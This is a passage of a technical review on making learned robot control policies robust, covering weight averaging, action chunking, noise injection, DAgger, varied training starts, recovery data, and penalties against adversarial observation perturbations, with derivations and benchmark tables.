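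The prediction loss fell smoothly during training, but the reward swung widely, even between consecutive weight updates. The researchers then took a version of the policy that earned a good reward and moved its weights slightly in two directions. The loss changed smoothly across these neighboring policies, while the reward jumped erratically.

The swings occur because each update uses a random batch of examples, which keeps the weights fluctuating. They continued even with fresh demonstrations at every update, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Changing the network's size or type and adding standard regularization didn't stop them either. Using larger batches and shrinking the updates faster did help, but made training slower or required more computation.

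A running average of the weights worked much better for its cost. After each update, it changes as follows:

new average = (1 - γ) × old average + γ × latest weights,

where γ is a small number. Training continues from the latest weights, but the robot uses the average. Block and colleagues explain the benefit with a cliff: the reward is high while the weights stay within a certain distance of the best ones and collapses beyond it, as when a walker either just keeps its balance or falls. Jitter can carry the latest weights over the edge while their average stays inside.

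Averaging reduced the swings in every setup Block and colleagues tried and never lowered performance. On some tasks, including Humanoid, the swings were milder even without averaging. Since the prediction loss barely reflects these swings, an engineer should choose between saved versions of a policy by running them.

Text generation has a similar feedback loop. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a correct text, but when it writes, each piece it produces becomes part of its input. Block and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then had versions of the model from successive training updates continue the same story, always choosing the most probable next piece.

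In the story, a boy, Tim, and his dog, Spot, find a ball near a pit. After update 15,037, Tim and Spot shared the ball. After update 15,038, a frog jumped out of the pit with the ball. After update 15,040, they fought over the ball and it rolled into the pit. The prediction loss barely changed between these updates. Averaging the weights reduced the fluctuations and gave the lowest prediction loss of any version, without the usual reduction in the size of the updates.

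Block and colleagues measured how much the generated texts differed, not how good they were. A different story isn't necessarily worse, so the evidence of harm is weaker here than for the walking robot.

Averaging also can't supply information that the demonstrations lack. In the two-system example, it would make the learner's response to x steadier, but that response would still be a guess.

### Executing several actions from one observation

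Action chunking changes how often the policy reacts. The policy predicts a sequence of actions, called a chunk, from one observation, and the robot executes all or part of it before the policy uses a new one. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that this can stop exponential growth if the system is stable without feedback. (Simchowitz worked on this paper too, and this Zhang is not the one from the observation attacks.)

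Suppose that the system shrinks an existing error by a factor ρ at each step while the policy isn't reacting to it. At the next observation, the policy's flawed response multiplies what remains by M. After a chunk of ℓ actions, the error has shrunk overall if

Mρ^ℓ < 1.

With ρ = 0.8, eight actions are enough when M = 5, but M = 25 requires 15. In the theorem, too, the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system and the policy. Above that length, the execution error is at most a constant times the prediction error, however long the task lasts.

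The theorem assumes that each chunk could come from a policy controlling some stable imagined system. It also requires the robot to execute the chunk. Predicting eight actions and executing only the first leaves the harmful feedback in place.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on tool hang, a robomimic benchmark task in which a robot arm performs a high-precision insertion. Their demonstrator was a trained, deterministic policy that received the full state, which ruled out two common explanations for why chunking helps: that it copes with hidden information, and that it copes with the varied habits of human demonstrators.

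Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting more actions than the robot executed made much less difference. The success rate fell again when chunks became very long. At 20 actions per second, a robot executing a 32-action chunk goes 1.6 seconds without new observations.

The theorem often applies to robot arms because the policy sends target positions to a fast low-level controller, which pulls the arm toward them and damps small errors. The simulated HalfCheetah robot had no such controller, and chunking ruined its performance. The one-number controller from the beginning shows why, since with a = 1.2 an error left uncorrected for 10 steps grows more than sixfold.

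### What the 2026 studies add about chunking

Later work suggests that stability is only part of the explanation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, delayed policies did at least as well as chunking.

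The robot therefore didn't need to commit to a whole sequence of actions. People react with a delay, and the observation from 10 steps earlier predicted the demonstrators' actions better than the current one did. Acting on older observations also reduced compounding error.

In other settings, a fixed delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to "implicit ensembling". A chunked policy learns to predict an action from the current observation, from the one before it and so on, so it behaves like a group of policies with different delays. In their simulated and real-robot tests, a chunked policy run with a randomly chosen delay at each step performed as well as ordinary chunking.

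*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tests whether robot tasks meet the theorem's main condition by adding a small error to one action and measuring whether the resulting difference grows or shrinks over the following steps. It runs this test on 12 simulated manipulation tasks with the remaining actions fixed, and on ten of them also with the policy choosing a new action at every step.

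Few states were clearly stable. Most could not be clearly classified either way, and in the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank. With the actions fixed, the median growth rate on demonstrated states was 0.009 per step for picking up a can and 0.017 for fitting a square nut, which would enlarge an error by about 24% and 50% respectively over 24 steps. The rate was higher on tool hang, the task where Zhang and colleagues had found a large benefit from chunking.

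This doesn't refute the theorem, whose definition of stability allows an error to grow at first as long as it shrinks later. Goyal found that most of the growth came early, and his measurements covered at most 24 steps. But a chunk of eight actions may end before the error starts to shrink, so chunking can help in practice without meeting the condition that would guarantee it. Choosing a new action at every step seldom made the errors shrink either, so switching to shorter chunks won't be enough if the policy has never learned to recover.

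### When chunking delays a needed reaction

When a policy responds poorly, feedback magnifies its errors, but feedback is also the only way to respond to an outside disturbance. Chunking reduces both the magnification of errors and the ability to respond to disturbances. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, reports that chunks typically last half a second to two seconds and that a vision-language-action model takes 50 to 300 milliseconds to compute one.

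If something changes at a random moment during a one-second chunk, the next observation comes half a second later on average, and the new actions follow 0.05 to 0.3 seconds after that. Until then, only the low-level controller responds, and it holds the arm to the commanded positions even if they no longer suit the situation.

*Adaptive Mean Flow for Responsive Closed-Loop Robot Control* (2026) gives direct evidence that chunking actions can harm performance. In a task where a robot pushes blocks into moving goal zones, two chunked policies did significantly worse than versions of the same policies that chose one action at a time. The researchers also added slowly varying disturbances to a robot's actions in Metaworld, another set of simulated manipulation tasks. In the ordinary test, without disturbances, every policy succeeded almost every time, but as the disturbances grew, a chunked policy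 did worst on average.

In *REACT* (2026), a robot using the model π0.5 had to pour rice up to a mark. When it executed all 50 actions of each predicted chunk, it kept pouring after the rice had passed the mark. If it executed only 10 actions before predicting again, two successive predictions could follow different plans for nearly the same scene, making the movement inconsistent where they met. One remedy, real-time chunking, holds fixed the actions that the robot will execute while the next chunk is being computed and generates the remaining actions to fit them.

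Executing a moderate number of actions from each chunk therefore often works best. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this pattern as common across the field. The right number depends on how quickly the scene can change, so the tester has to include changes that happen while the robot is executing a chunk.

The benchmark *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) makes the same change to a scene either before the robot starts an instruction or partway through. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the timing from the difficulty of the changed scene. Another version of the test discards any actions still queued when the change occurs. If the robot then succeeds, those outdated actions probably caused the failure. *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) measures reactivity by comparing each executed action with the one the same policy would choose from the current observation.

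### Adding noise while the expert demonstrates

Noise injection changes the demonstrations so that they include recoveries. It works like this:

1. The expert chooses an action.
2. The system adds random noise to the action before executing it.
3. The recording keeps the expert's intended action, without the noise.
4. The expert responds to the state that results, which shows the learner how to correct the deviation.

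Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting some demonstrations this way and the rest without noise. For an even mixture, they prove that

execution error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × prediction error on the mixture,

where σ is the size of the noise and both errors are squared. The bound grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially, and the system doesn't have to be stable without control. The expert does have to keep it stable, and both the system and the policies have to respond smoothly. Doubling the noise cuts the multiplier to a quarter, but only up to a limit that depends on that smoothness.

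The noise doesn't have to push the state in every direction, because it enters the system through the actions, just as the policy's errors do. The noisy demonstrations therefore spread out most in the directions where the closed loop magnifies errors most, so the learner trains most on deviations in those directions.

The demonstrations without noise are necessary because noise can keep the expert away from its usual path. Suppose the expert moves the state to zero in one step. With noise in many dimensions, the state almost always lands some distance from zero, because the components of the noise are rarely all small. A learner could match the expert at all of these states and still act wrongly at zero, a mistake that one run without noise would expose.

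Zhang and colleagues tested noise injection on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, using trained policies as the experts. The largest noise on HalfCheetah changed each of the six action values by about 0.4, on a scale from -1 to 1. Even at this level, learning from the intended actions improved performance, while learning from the noisy actions severely hurt it. The share of noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough of them.

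Noise also helped the robot arm on the tool-hang task, but it combines poorly with long action chunks. A learner that predicts 32 actions from one observation would have to predict the expert's corrections to noise that hasn't occurred yet, so those corrections look like random variation in the data.

A simulated expert can tolerate being perturbed by noise, but a person guiding a real robot through delicate work may not be able to. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous tasks. On Humanoid, the robot sometimes fell, so they limited the noise to keep the total length of the expert's runs to at least about 80% of the full length.

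### Asking the expert to correct the learner's own states

Demonstrations with added noise show how the expert recovers near its own path, but the learner may stray elsewhere. DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects the expert's corrections in the states the learner reaches. An engineer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and runs it, often with the expert taking some of the actions. The expert then labels each state in the run with the action it would have taken. The engineer adds these labeled states to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

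In the two-system example, the first run would leave x slightly away from zero, and the expert's answer at that state would reveal the missing response. DAgger avoids the exponential lower bounds because it obtains information that the original demonstrations don't contain.

It is also the most demanding, because the expert has to remain available throughout training and someone has to let an unreliable policy control the system. A human expert may find it difficult to answer, because they have to choose an exact movement for a situation that somebody else's controller created.

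Zhang and colleagues compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, a method that adapts the noise to the learner's errors. All three used the same total number of training runs, which DAgger and DART split into five rounds. Noise injection matched both on HalfCheetah, although it collected all its data at once and never ran the learner. On Humanoid, DAgger could do worse, which they attribute to poor runs by the learner. If the robot falls early, the expert spends much of its effort on states from which there is little left to learn.

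These experiments used experts that could label any state instantly and learners that received accurate states, so they don't show that noise injection can replace correction when a policy has learned to rely on a false cue, as in causal confusion. Correction doesn't guarantee success in such cases either, since Lee's drone policy still failed most of its missions after training with the expert's corrections.

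## Widening the range of states met in training

Noise injection and DAgger both need an expert to supply the right actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent can find those actions by trial and error once it is in an unfamiliar state. The trainer only has to get it into such states, and in a simulator the easiest way is to start some training runs in them.

### Why the starts matter even for a robot with one start

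Varied starts in training can help even a robot that will always begin from the same pose. Suppose an arm has to pick up a peg and push it into a hole. An untrained policy almost never brings the peg to the hole, so it gets almost no practice at insertion.

Training improves a policy mostly in the states it visits often. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, write a common objective for learning the values of actions as

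sum over states of (share of visits to the state) × (average squared error in that state).

If the agent stored a separate value for each state, updating one would not change the others. A neural network has far fewer parameters than there are states, so an update that makes it more accurate in one state often makes it less accurate in others, especially those the agent rarely visits.

### A bound based on coverage

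In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Kakade and Langford studied training with a restart distribution, which gives the probability that a training run begins in each state. This distribution can differ from the one the agent will face in use.

Let d\*(s) be the share of its time that a good policy spends in state s when it begins from the start that matters, with later steps discounted. Let μ(s) be the share of training runs that begin in s. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the largest ratio between them the distribution mismatch coefficient:

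C = max over s of d\*(s) / μ(s).

Now let ε measure what the trained policy still gets wrong. In each state, work out how much it would gain by taking the best action once and then carrying on as before, and average this over the states it visits in training. Then

return of the good policy - return of the trained policy ≤ C × ε / (1 - γ)²,

where both returns are from the start that matters and γ is the discount factor. The proof takes three steps:

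1. The difference in return equals the average advantage of the good policy's actions, taken over the states that the good policy visits, divided by 1 - γ.
2. The first step of a run carries a share 1 - γ of its discounted weight, so training spends at least (1 - γ)μ(s) of its time in s. The good policy therefore visits no state more than C/(1 - γ) times as often as training does.
3. The average possible gain over the good policy's states is then at most C/(1 - γ) times ε.

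Suppose a region takes up 20% of the good policy's time but only 0.1% of training starts. Its ratio is 0.2/0.001, or 200. Starting 2% of training runs there would lower the ratio to 10. If no runs started there, the ratio would be infinite and the guarantee would disappear. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the ratio is finite only if the training starts cover every state involved. Runs that start elsewhere may enter the region, but a half-trained policy may never reach it, so the worst-case calculation doesn't count them.

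The bound is more useful for comparing start distributions than for predicting returns. With γ = 0.99, C = 200 and ε = 0.001, it allows a shortfall of 2,000, even though a task with rewards of at most 1 per step has a maximum return of 100. *A Novel Framework for Policy Mirror Descent with General Parameterization* (2023) describes the worst-case value of such a coefficient as very pessimistic.

The best starts, by this measure, are the states that the good policy visits. If a share w of training runs start in states drawn from its visits, C can't exceed 1/w, so starting 10% of runs this way is enough to keep C at 10 or below. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) trained two agents on a simulated task of organizing objects on a table, one from the usual starts and the other from states that an optimal policy visits.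 When both were tested from the usual starts, the agent trained from the optimal policy's states had learned faster and performed nearly 18% better.

In most tasks nobody knows a good policy's states before training, so the trainer has to guess them.

### Broader starting poses

The simplest guess is a wider range of poses. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, drew each joint's starting angle uniformly between

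κ × the joint's lower limit and κ × its upper limit,

where κ sets the width of the range. The simulator only has to accept chosen joint angles. They trained TD3 policies on four simulated robots, 10 times for each setting. The table gives average returns.

| Robot | κ in the test | Trained and tested on usual starts | Trained on usual starts, tested on broad ones | Trained and tested on broad starts |
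|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 3,422 | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 2,808 | 2,118 | 2,002 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 2,300 | 761 | 1,358 |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,459 | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 2,459 | 199 | 1,793 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 2,459 | 10 | 585 |

Walker2D gained the most from broad training. At κ = 0.3, the broadly trained policy's return stayed within 4% of the usual figure, while the narrowly trained policy lost three-quarters of its return. HalfCheetah gained nothing. Reda and colleagues suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable enough on the ground to settle into similar states soon after almost any start.

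Broad training was also slower on most of the robots and ended with lower returns. Part of that drop must come from harder starts, since a walker that begins with its legs at the limits of their range may fall whatever the policy does. The table doesn't show how much of the drop this explains, because it doesn't give the broadly trained policies' returns from the usual start.

### Restarting from remembered states

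Tavakoli and colleagues restart the agent from states it has already visited rather than from invented poses. The simulator has to save and reload its complete state, but nobody has to specify which states are possible.

In one version, the program keeps 20,000 recent states, and 10% of all training steps come from short runs of up to 10 steps that begin in one of them. It either picks the state at random or favors those where the value estimate was most wrong, as measured by

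reward + γ × value of the next state - value of this state.

They added this to PPO and tested the agents from the usual starting states. The restarts helped slightly on HalfCheetah and a lot on Humanoid. Favoring states with large errors worked slightly better than choosing states at random on HalfCheetah but worse on Humanoid. With five training runs each, neither rule was clearly better.

Another version keeps the episodes with the highest returns and restarts from states along them. Tavakoli and colleagues tried it on a variant of Thrower that gives a reward only when the ball lands in the goal region. Over 42 training runs, the agent with restarts learned every time and succeeded in just under 50% of test throws. Ordinary PPO learned nothing useful in 80% of its runs and did equally well in the rest, so the restarts made learning more reliable but did not improve the best policies.

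The experiment counted only runs in which the ball hit the goal by luck within the first 50,000 steps, which happened about 10% of the time. A memory of good runs can keep an agent from losing a rare success, but the agent has to reach the first one some other way. The tests also began from the usual starts, so they show that restarts help a policy from those starts but don't measure its robustness to others.

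### Working outward from the goal

When only the goal earns a reward, the first success is the hard part. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by starting the agent almost at the goal and moving the starts away as it improves:

1. Put the robot in one known goal state.
2. Take random actions for 50 steps at a time, from the goal and later from other useful starts, until there are 10,000 states to choose from.
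3. Train from 200 of these, plus 100 useful starts from earlier rounds so that the policy doesn't forget them.
4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time. The rest are too hard to learn from yet or need no more practice.
5. Return to step 2 with the starts that remain.

The simulator must be able to load any chosen state, and the trainer must supply one example of success. Random actions must also be able to lead from the goal to every start of interest and back, which rules out tasks with irreversible steps.

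Using TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, Florensa and colleagues compared training outward from the goal with training from starts spread evenly over all the feasible ones. In one task a robot arm put a tight-fitting ring on a peg, and in another it inserted a key and turned it. Training from evenly spread starts reached the goal from about 10% of starts with the ring and 2% with the key. Those were mostly starts where the task was nearly done, since the ring was already on the peg in 14% of the test starts. Training outward from the goal also succeeded from many distant starts.

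Evenly spread starts failed here, although they keep C finite, because the bound takes ε as given and training can't make ε small in states from which the agent never earns a reward. In a simpler maze task, some policies trained from such starts learned to approach the goal from only one side, probably because their few early successes had all come from that side.

When the program expanded from every start in step 4 instead of only the useful ones, the agent learned more slowly, though still faster than with starts spread evenly. All the arm's starts had zero velocity, so the method as tested gave the agent no practice at recovering from a stumble or a shove.

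### Returning to the agent's own weak spots

Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which Lan and colleagues developed to reduce failures in the relay test, combines remembered states with a rule for choosing the hardest useful ones:

1. Some runs begin from the usual start and last up to 1,000 steps. Others begin from a saved state and are much shorter, because most relay failures come soon after the takeover.
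2. The program scores each visited state by the total reward over the next 50 steps and saves the highest-scoring ones. This keeps out most states in which the robot is already falling.
3. To choose a restart, it draws five saved states whose scores are still good by the agent's current standard, and takes the one with the lowest value estimate.

The simulator again has to save and load complete states. The task also has to give rewards often enough for the 50-step score to be informative.

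The table shows failure rates in the relay test for ordinary SAC and for SAC with two kinds of extra starting states. One kind comes from 16 other agents, which the researchers had to train first, and the other comes from Self-Trajectory Augmentation.

| Robot | Strangers | SAC | States from 16 other agents | Self-Trajectory Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
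| Humanoid | PPO trained against disturbed observations | 83.8% | 58.1% | 25.2% |
| Walker2d | SAC | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | SAC | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

Self-Trajectory Augmentation did best on Humanoid, where 16 agents can't cover all the ways of running. States from other agents worked better on the one-legged Hopper, which has fewer ways to move. The variety of the added states matters more here than their novelty. When they came from only one other agent, SAC's failure rate on Humanoid rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the policy overfitted to that agent's runs.

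The extra starts did not noticeably hurt performance from the usual start, where average returns were slightly higher on all three robots after the same three million training steps.

Much of the benefit comes from choosing the saved state with the lowest value estimate. On Humanoid with SAC strangers, picking a saved state at random gave a failure rate of 19.7%, taking the lower-valued of two gave 8.5%, and taking the lowest-valued of five gave 5.8%. The same estimates predicted individual failures poorly, but a rule for choosing training states can often be wrong and still help. Choosing by value estimate helped less on Hopper, where the estimates for familiar and unfamiliar states are almost the same.

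### What wider starts cost

The most common drawback is slower training, because the agent has to learn more behavior from the same number of steps. A small network may also be unable to learn all of it. Suppose a policy can only push equally hard from every start. The usual start needs a push of 1, a new start needs a push of 2, and the loss is the squared error. If 90% of training runs begin at the usual start, the best single push is 1.1, which gives a loss of 0.01 there. If only half do, the best push is 1.5 and the loss at the usual start is 0.25, or 25 times as much. A policy that could adjust its push to each start would have zero loss at both.

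More training can't fix this, because the objective has changed. *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (2022) states formally that, with good coverage, a policy that training can't improve locally is nearly the best overall, but only to the extent that the available policies can represent the improvements. Tavakoli and colleagues recommend keeping the usual starts in the mixture and using a network large enough for the problem.

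Some starting states are physically impossible. Florensa and colleagues point out that a small random change to a robot arm's joint angles can put its hand inside a solid object, so they generate new starts by taking random actions instead. Other states are physically possible but leave the policy no way to recover, such as a walker that has already fallen halfway to the ground.

On a real robot, someone has to put everything back after each run. If nobody does, the agent may stay where reward is easy to collect and never practice the whole task. Sharma and colleagues warn that agents can collect a lot of reward while training without these resets and still not learn a good policy, so the policy needs separate tests from the task's normal starting state.

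To tell these problems apart, the trainer should plot success separately for the usual starts and for each kind of new start.

| Problem | Training curves | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Success from the usual start rises late but is still rising | Later copies of the policy fail from fewer new starts |
| Network too small | Success from the usual start levels off below that of narrow training | New starts improve while the usual start gets worse, and a larger network removes the conflict |
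| Impossible starts | Success from one kind of start levels off at the same point in every run | The same starts defeat every policy, including one trained only on them |
| No resets | Reward during training is high or steady | The policy does poorly from a proper start |

### Varied resets for robot arms in 2026

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, took broad starts much further. Their system, OmniReset, trains PPO on simulated arms from four kinds of start:

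- the object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere else in the workspace;
- the gripper is close to the object or touching it;
- the gripper holds the object in the air;
- the object is at or near its goal, for example with a peg partly inserted, and the gripper is close to it or touching it.

A program generates the starting states from 1,000 possible grasps and from small random forces that dislodge the object from its goal. It rejects any state in which bodies overlap, then runs the simulator for a few steps to let the remaining states settle. Yin and colleagues found that invalid starting states could destabilize training.

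OmniReset has no schedule of easy and hard starts. PPO still learned to succeed near the goal first and from farther away later, the order Florensa and colleagues had built in by hand. This took many simulations in parallel. With fewer, the policies made progress from starts near the goal but not on the full task, much as happened with the ring and the key. The new reward also includes the distance to the goal, so the number of simulations may not be the only reason a schedule was unnecessary.

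Unlike OmniReset, three comparison methods each received 100 successful demonstrations. They made some progress when the object always began in nearly the same place, but struggled when it could begin anywhere in an area of about 40 by 30 cm. OmniReset's success rate barely fell when the researchers disturbed the starts with strong forces, while the other methods' rates fell quickly under weak ones.

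These policies received the exact positions of the objects. For a real robot, Yin and colleagues trained a camera-based policy to imitate them, using 80,000 simulated runs.

| Success rate | Peg insertion | Screwing in a table leg | Drawer insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, simulation | 95.0% | 93.9% | 89.6% |
| Camera policy, simulation | 55.5% | 43.7% | 84.0% |
| Camera policy, real robot | 85.4% | 56.4% | 15.4% |
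| Camera policy, real robot, first try | 22.0% | 43.6% | 5.8% |
| Cloned from 100 real demonstrations | 2.4% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

About three-quarters of the peg successes on the real robot came after a failed first try, so the policy had learned to recover and try again. Simulated scores predicted real ones poorly, though, and the drawer was the camera policy's best task in simulation but its worst on the robot. The comparison with cloning is lopsided because one policy learned from 80,000 runs and the other from 100.

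The simulation results confirm the older finding that training from a wider range of starting states produces policies that work from more states, and extend it to harder tasks. The real-robot results show that some of this ability can carry over from simulation, but they don't isolate the effect of the starting states. None of this work repeats the relay test with Self-Trajectory Augmentation on newer agents.

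### Recovery data

A policy that learns from demonstrations can also be trained on more states if people record demonstrations of recovering from trouble. Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found them in only 3.68% of episodes in a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations.

Their method starts from a cloned policy. A person watches it run and takes over when it seems about to fail. The person moves the robot back to a familiar state, completes the current step of the task, and then ends the run. The researchers add the person's actions and any runs the policy completed alone to the training data, retrain the policy, and repeat.

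Moving back undoes progress, so it would be a mistake in an ordinary demonstration. Hu and colleagues argue that moving back is easier to learn than the task itself, because the policy can return to any of many earlier states, while getting a hanger into a collar takes a precise movement. The policy then only needs to act well in familiar states and get roughly back to them from others. If each attempt independently succeeds half the time and the policy can always move back after a failure, it succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time. But attempts aren't always independent, since a policy that misjudges where the collar is may miss it in the same way each time.

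With five hours of data, a two-armed robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. Two earlier systems reached 75.0% with about 89 hours of data and roughly 63.6% with 116 hours. Given sampling error alone, the true success rate behind the 78.3% could be from about 66% to 87%, and the robots differed, so the evidence is stronger for the saving in data than for the higher success rate. On their own robot, Hu and colleagues needed at most half as much data as with full demonstrations. Their method also consistently did better than HG-DAgger, in which a person takes over in the same way but usually continues straight on with the task.

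They also report that policies from later rounds made more recoveries and succeeded more often. Those policies were also trained on more data of every kind, so the correlation doesn't show that the recoveries caused the success.

Work from 2026 tries to make recovery data easier to obtain. *EgoRecovery* (2026) notes that covering many kinds of failure takes many varied recordings, and collects some of them as first-person videos of people recovering with their own hands. The videos teach the policy when to correct and by how much, but it still learns the direction of movement and the contact with objects from robot data. *Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) checks whether a recovery ended in a state from which the policy could continue, and separately checks which actions in the recovery are good enough to imitate. This second check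 matters because a recovery can end well but include clumsy actions that the policy should not learn.

In both the recovery results and the simulated ones, training away from the usual path made policies more reliable. But the training has to include the kind of change the robot will face. On LIBERO-Plus, for example, retraining with new cameras and lighting did little to help with new start poses.

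### When nobody can reset the robot

If a simulator reproduces the task well, the trainer can vary the starting states in simulation and then move the trained policy to the robot. This is the best choice when the movements are the hard part of the task, as in fitting a peg. It is a weaker choice when the simulator gets contact or appearance wrong, and the drawer result shows how much performance can drop.

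If the robot can undo its own work, it can learn to reset itself. Sharma and colleagues train two policies that take turns. The forward policy does the task, and the backward policy returns the robot to states like those in a small set of demonstrations. A classifier C(s) estimates the probability that state s came from the demonstrations, and the backward policy earns

-log(1 - C(s)),

which is high when the classifier can't tell its states from the demonstrated ones. The forward policy therefore begins sometimes near the goal and sometimes far from it, which brings its starts closer to the good policy's states, as the coverage bound recommends. On three simulated tasks that pay only for success, this matched or beat earlier methods, and on the hardest it gained more than 40 percentage points where the others failed completely.

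If a person can watch the robot and intervene, collecting recovery data requires no resets beyond those already done between demonstrations. If the robot can only start from its usual state and nobody can intervene, the trainer can run another policy or a few random actions for a random time before the learning policy takes over. This reaches a smaller range of states, and the random actions must be gentle enough not to break anything.

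None of these methods makes it safe to practice a mistake that can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. The robot has to practice that part of the task in simulation or with a replaceable object.

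## Training a policy to react less to small changes, and proving bounds

Training from more starting states teaches a policy what to do in those states, but it doesn't help when a sensor reports the wrong state. To address this, researchers have mostly tried to make the policy's actions change less when its observations change slightly. Some also prove a limit on how much harm a given error can do. Both approaches have to avoid producing a policy that is unaffected by sensor errors but fails at its task, like the cart-pole policy that drops the pole because it always pushes left.

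### From a bound on lost return to a penalty

In the 2020 paper that introduced the state-adversarial decision process, Zhang and colleagues proved that a policy can't lose much return if false observations hardly change its action probabilities. They measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a policy pushes left with probability 0.9 after a true observation and 0.7 after a false one, the distance is 0.2. Let D be the largest such distance over all states and all false observations within the budget. Then

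lost return ≤ 2 [1 + γ/(1 - γ)²] × R × D,

where R is the size of the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. The lost return is the gap between the policy's ordinary return and its return under the worst adversary.

They derive this from an earlier theorem about replacing one policy with another. A simpler argument gives almost the same limit:

1. Run the policy twice from the same state, once with true observations and once with false ones, and match the random choices as closely as possible. At each step, the two runs then pick different actions with probability at most D.
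2. Until that happens, both runs are in the same state and earn the same rewards. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most tD.
3. Once they have separated, their rewards can differ by at most 2R per step. With discounting, the total is at most 2RD × (1 + 2γ + 3γ² + ...), or 2RD/(1 - γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the published bound is 19,802D and the simpler one is 20,000D. No policy can lose more than 200 in that case, so both bounds are uninformative unless D is below about 0.01. They give a reason to keep D small but can't be used to predict returns.

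To turn the bound into a training method, Zhang and colleagues need a version of D that is easy to compute. A PPO policy for a robot usually draws each action from a bell curve with mean μ and a spread σ that doesn't depend on the observation. For one action, a standard inequality then gives

D ≤ (largest change in μ) / 2σ.

Their version of PPO, called SA-PPO, adds this penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

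½ × sum over visited states s of [max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) - μ(s))² / σ²].

Here B(s) is the set of false observations that the budget allows. With several actions, the penalty sums their squared terms before taking the maximum. The setting κ controls the penalty's weight. A low penalty doesn't prove that D is small, because the bound depends on the worst state anywhere, while the penalty covers only states that the policy visited in training.

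The same idea works for other algorithms. For DDPG, a forerunner of TD3 with deterministic actions, the penalty is the largest distance between the action for the true observation and the action for a false one. DQN takes the action with the highest value estimate, so its choice can't change gradually. Its penalty therefore encourages the preferred action's estimate to remain higher than the others by a small margin for every observation within the budget.

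### Approximating the worst observation

Each training update requires finding the false observation that changes the action most. Gradient ascent can't take a first step from the true observation, because the change in action and its gradient are both zero there.

One remedy is to add random noise to each gradient ascent step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. In the PPO and DDPG experiments, 10 such steps were enough. Training didn't take 10 times as long, because simulating the robot took most of the time in many tasks. The search can still stop at a local maximum, so the penalty may understate the worst case.

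The alternative, convex relaxation, replaces each bend in the network's activation functions with a simpler region that contains it. This gives an upper limit on the true change, though the limit may be far too high. For example, a network that makes two copies of an input and subtracts one from the other always outputs zero. The crudest form of relaxation, which tracks only a range for each number, treats the copies as unrelated, so an input error of up to 0.1 seems to allow an output of up to 0.2. Zhang and colleagues used a tighter form, which can take about three times as long as running the network once.

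### Returns with the penalty

The next table gives average returns without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks. The second row shows an older defense, which attacks the policy during half of its training.

| Training | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | Humanoid (ε = 0.075) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,168 → 734 | 4,620 → 914 | 5,271 → 884 |
| PPO, attacked in half of training | 174 → 42 | -11 → -12 | 234 → 98 |
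| SA-PPO, noisy search | 3,523 → 1,403 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 6,624 → 6,074 |
| SA-PPO, convex relaxation | 3,704 → 1,224 | 4,487 → 2,076 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

With the noisy search, SA-PPO kept 92% of its return on Humanoid but only 40% on Hopper. Policies trained with the older defense barely learned the task. To check that the improvement wasn't luck, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each robot, and the median SA-PPO policy did better under attack in every comparison.

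The choice of search had a less consistent effect. The noisy search gave a higher return under attack than convex relaxation for all three robots trained with PPO. But a DDPG policy that balanced a pendulum kept its full return of 1,000 under attack when trained with convex relaxation, compared with 423 with the noisy search and 92 with no penalty.

On Atari games, the penalty almost eliminated the damage from attacks that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. In BankHeist, an attack cut an ordinary DQN policy's score from 1,308 to 56, but cut the score of a policy trained with convex relaxation only from 1,235 to 1,232. In Freeway, the ordinary policy fell from 34 to 0, while the defended policy scored 30 with or without the attack, four points less than the ordinary policy scored when it wasn't attacked.

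### Smoother actions on a real drone

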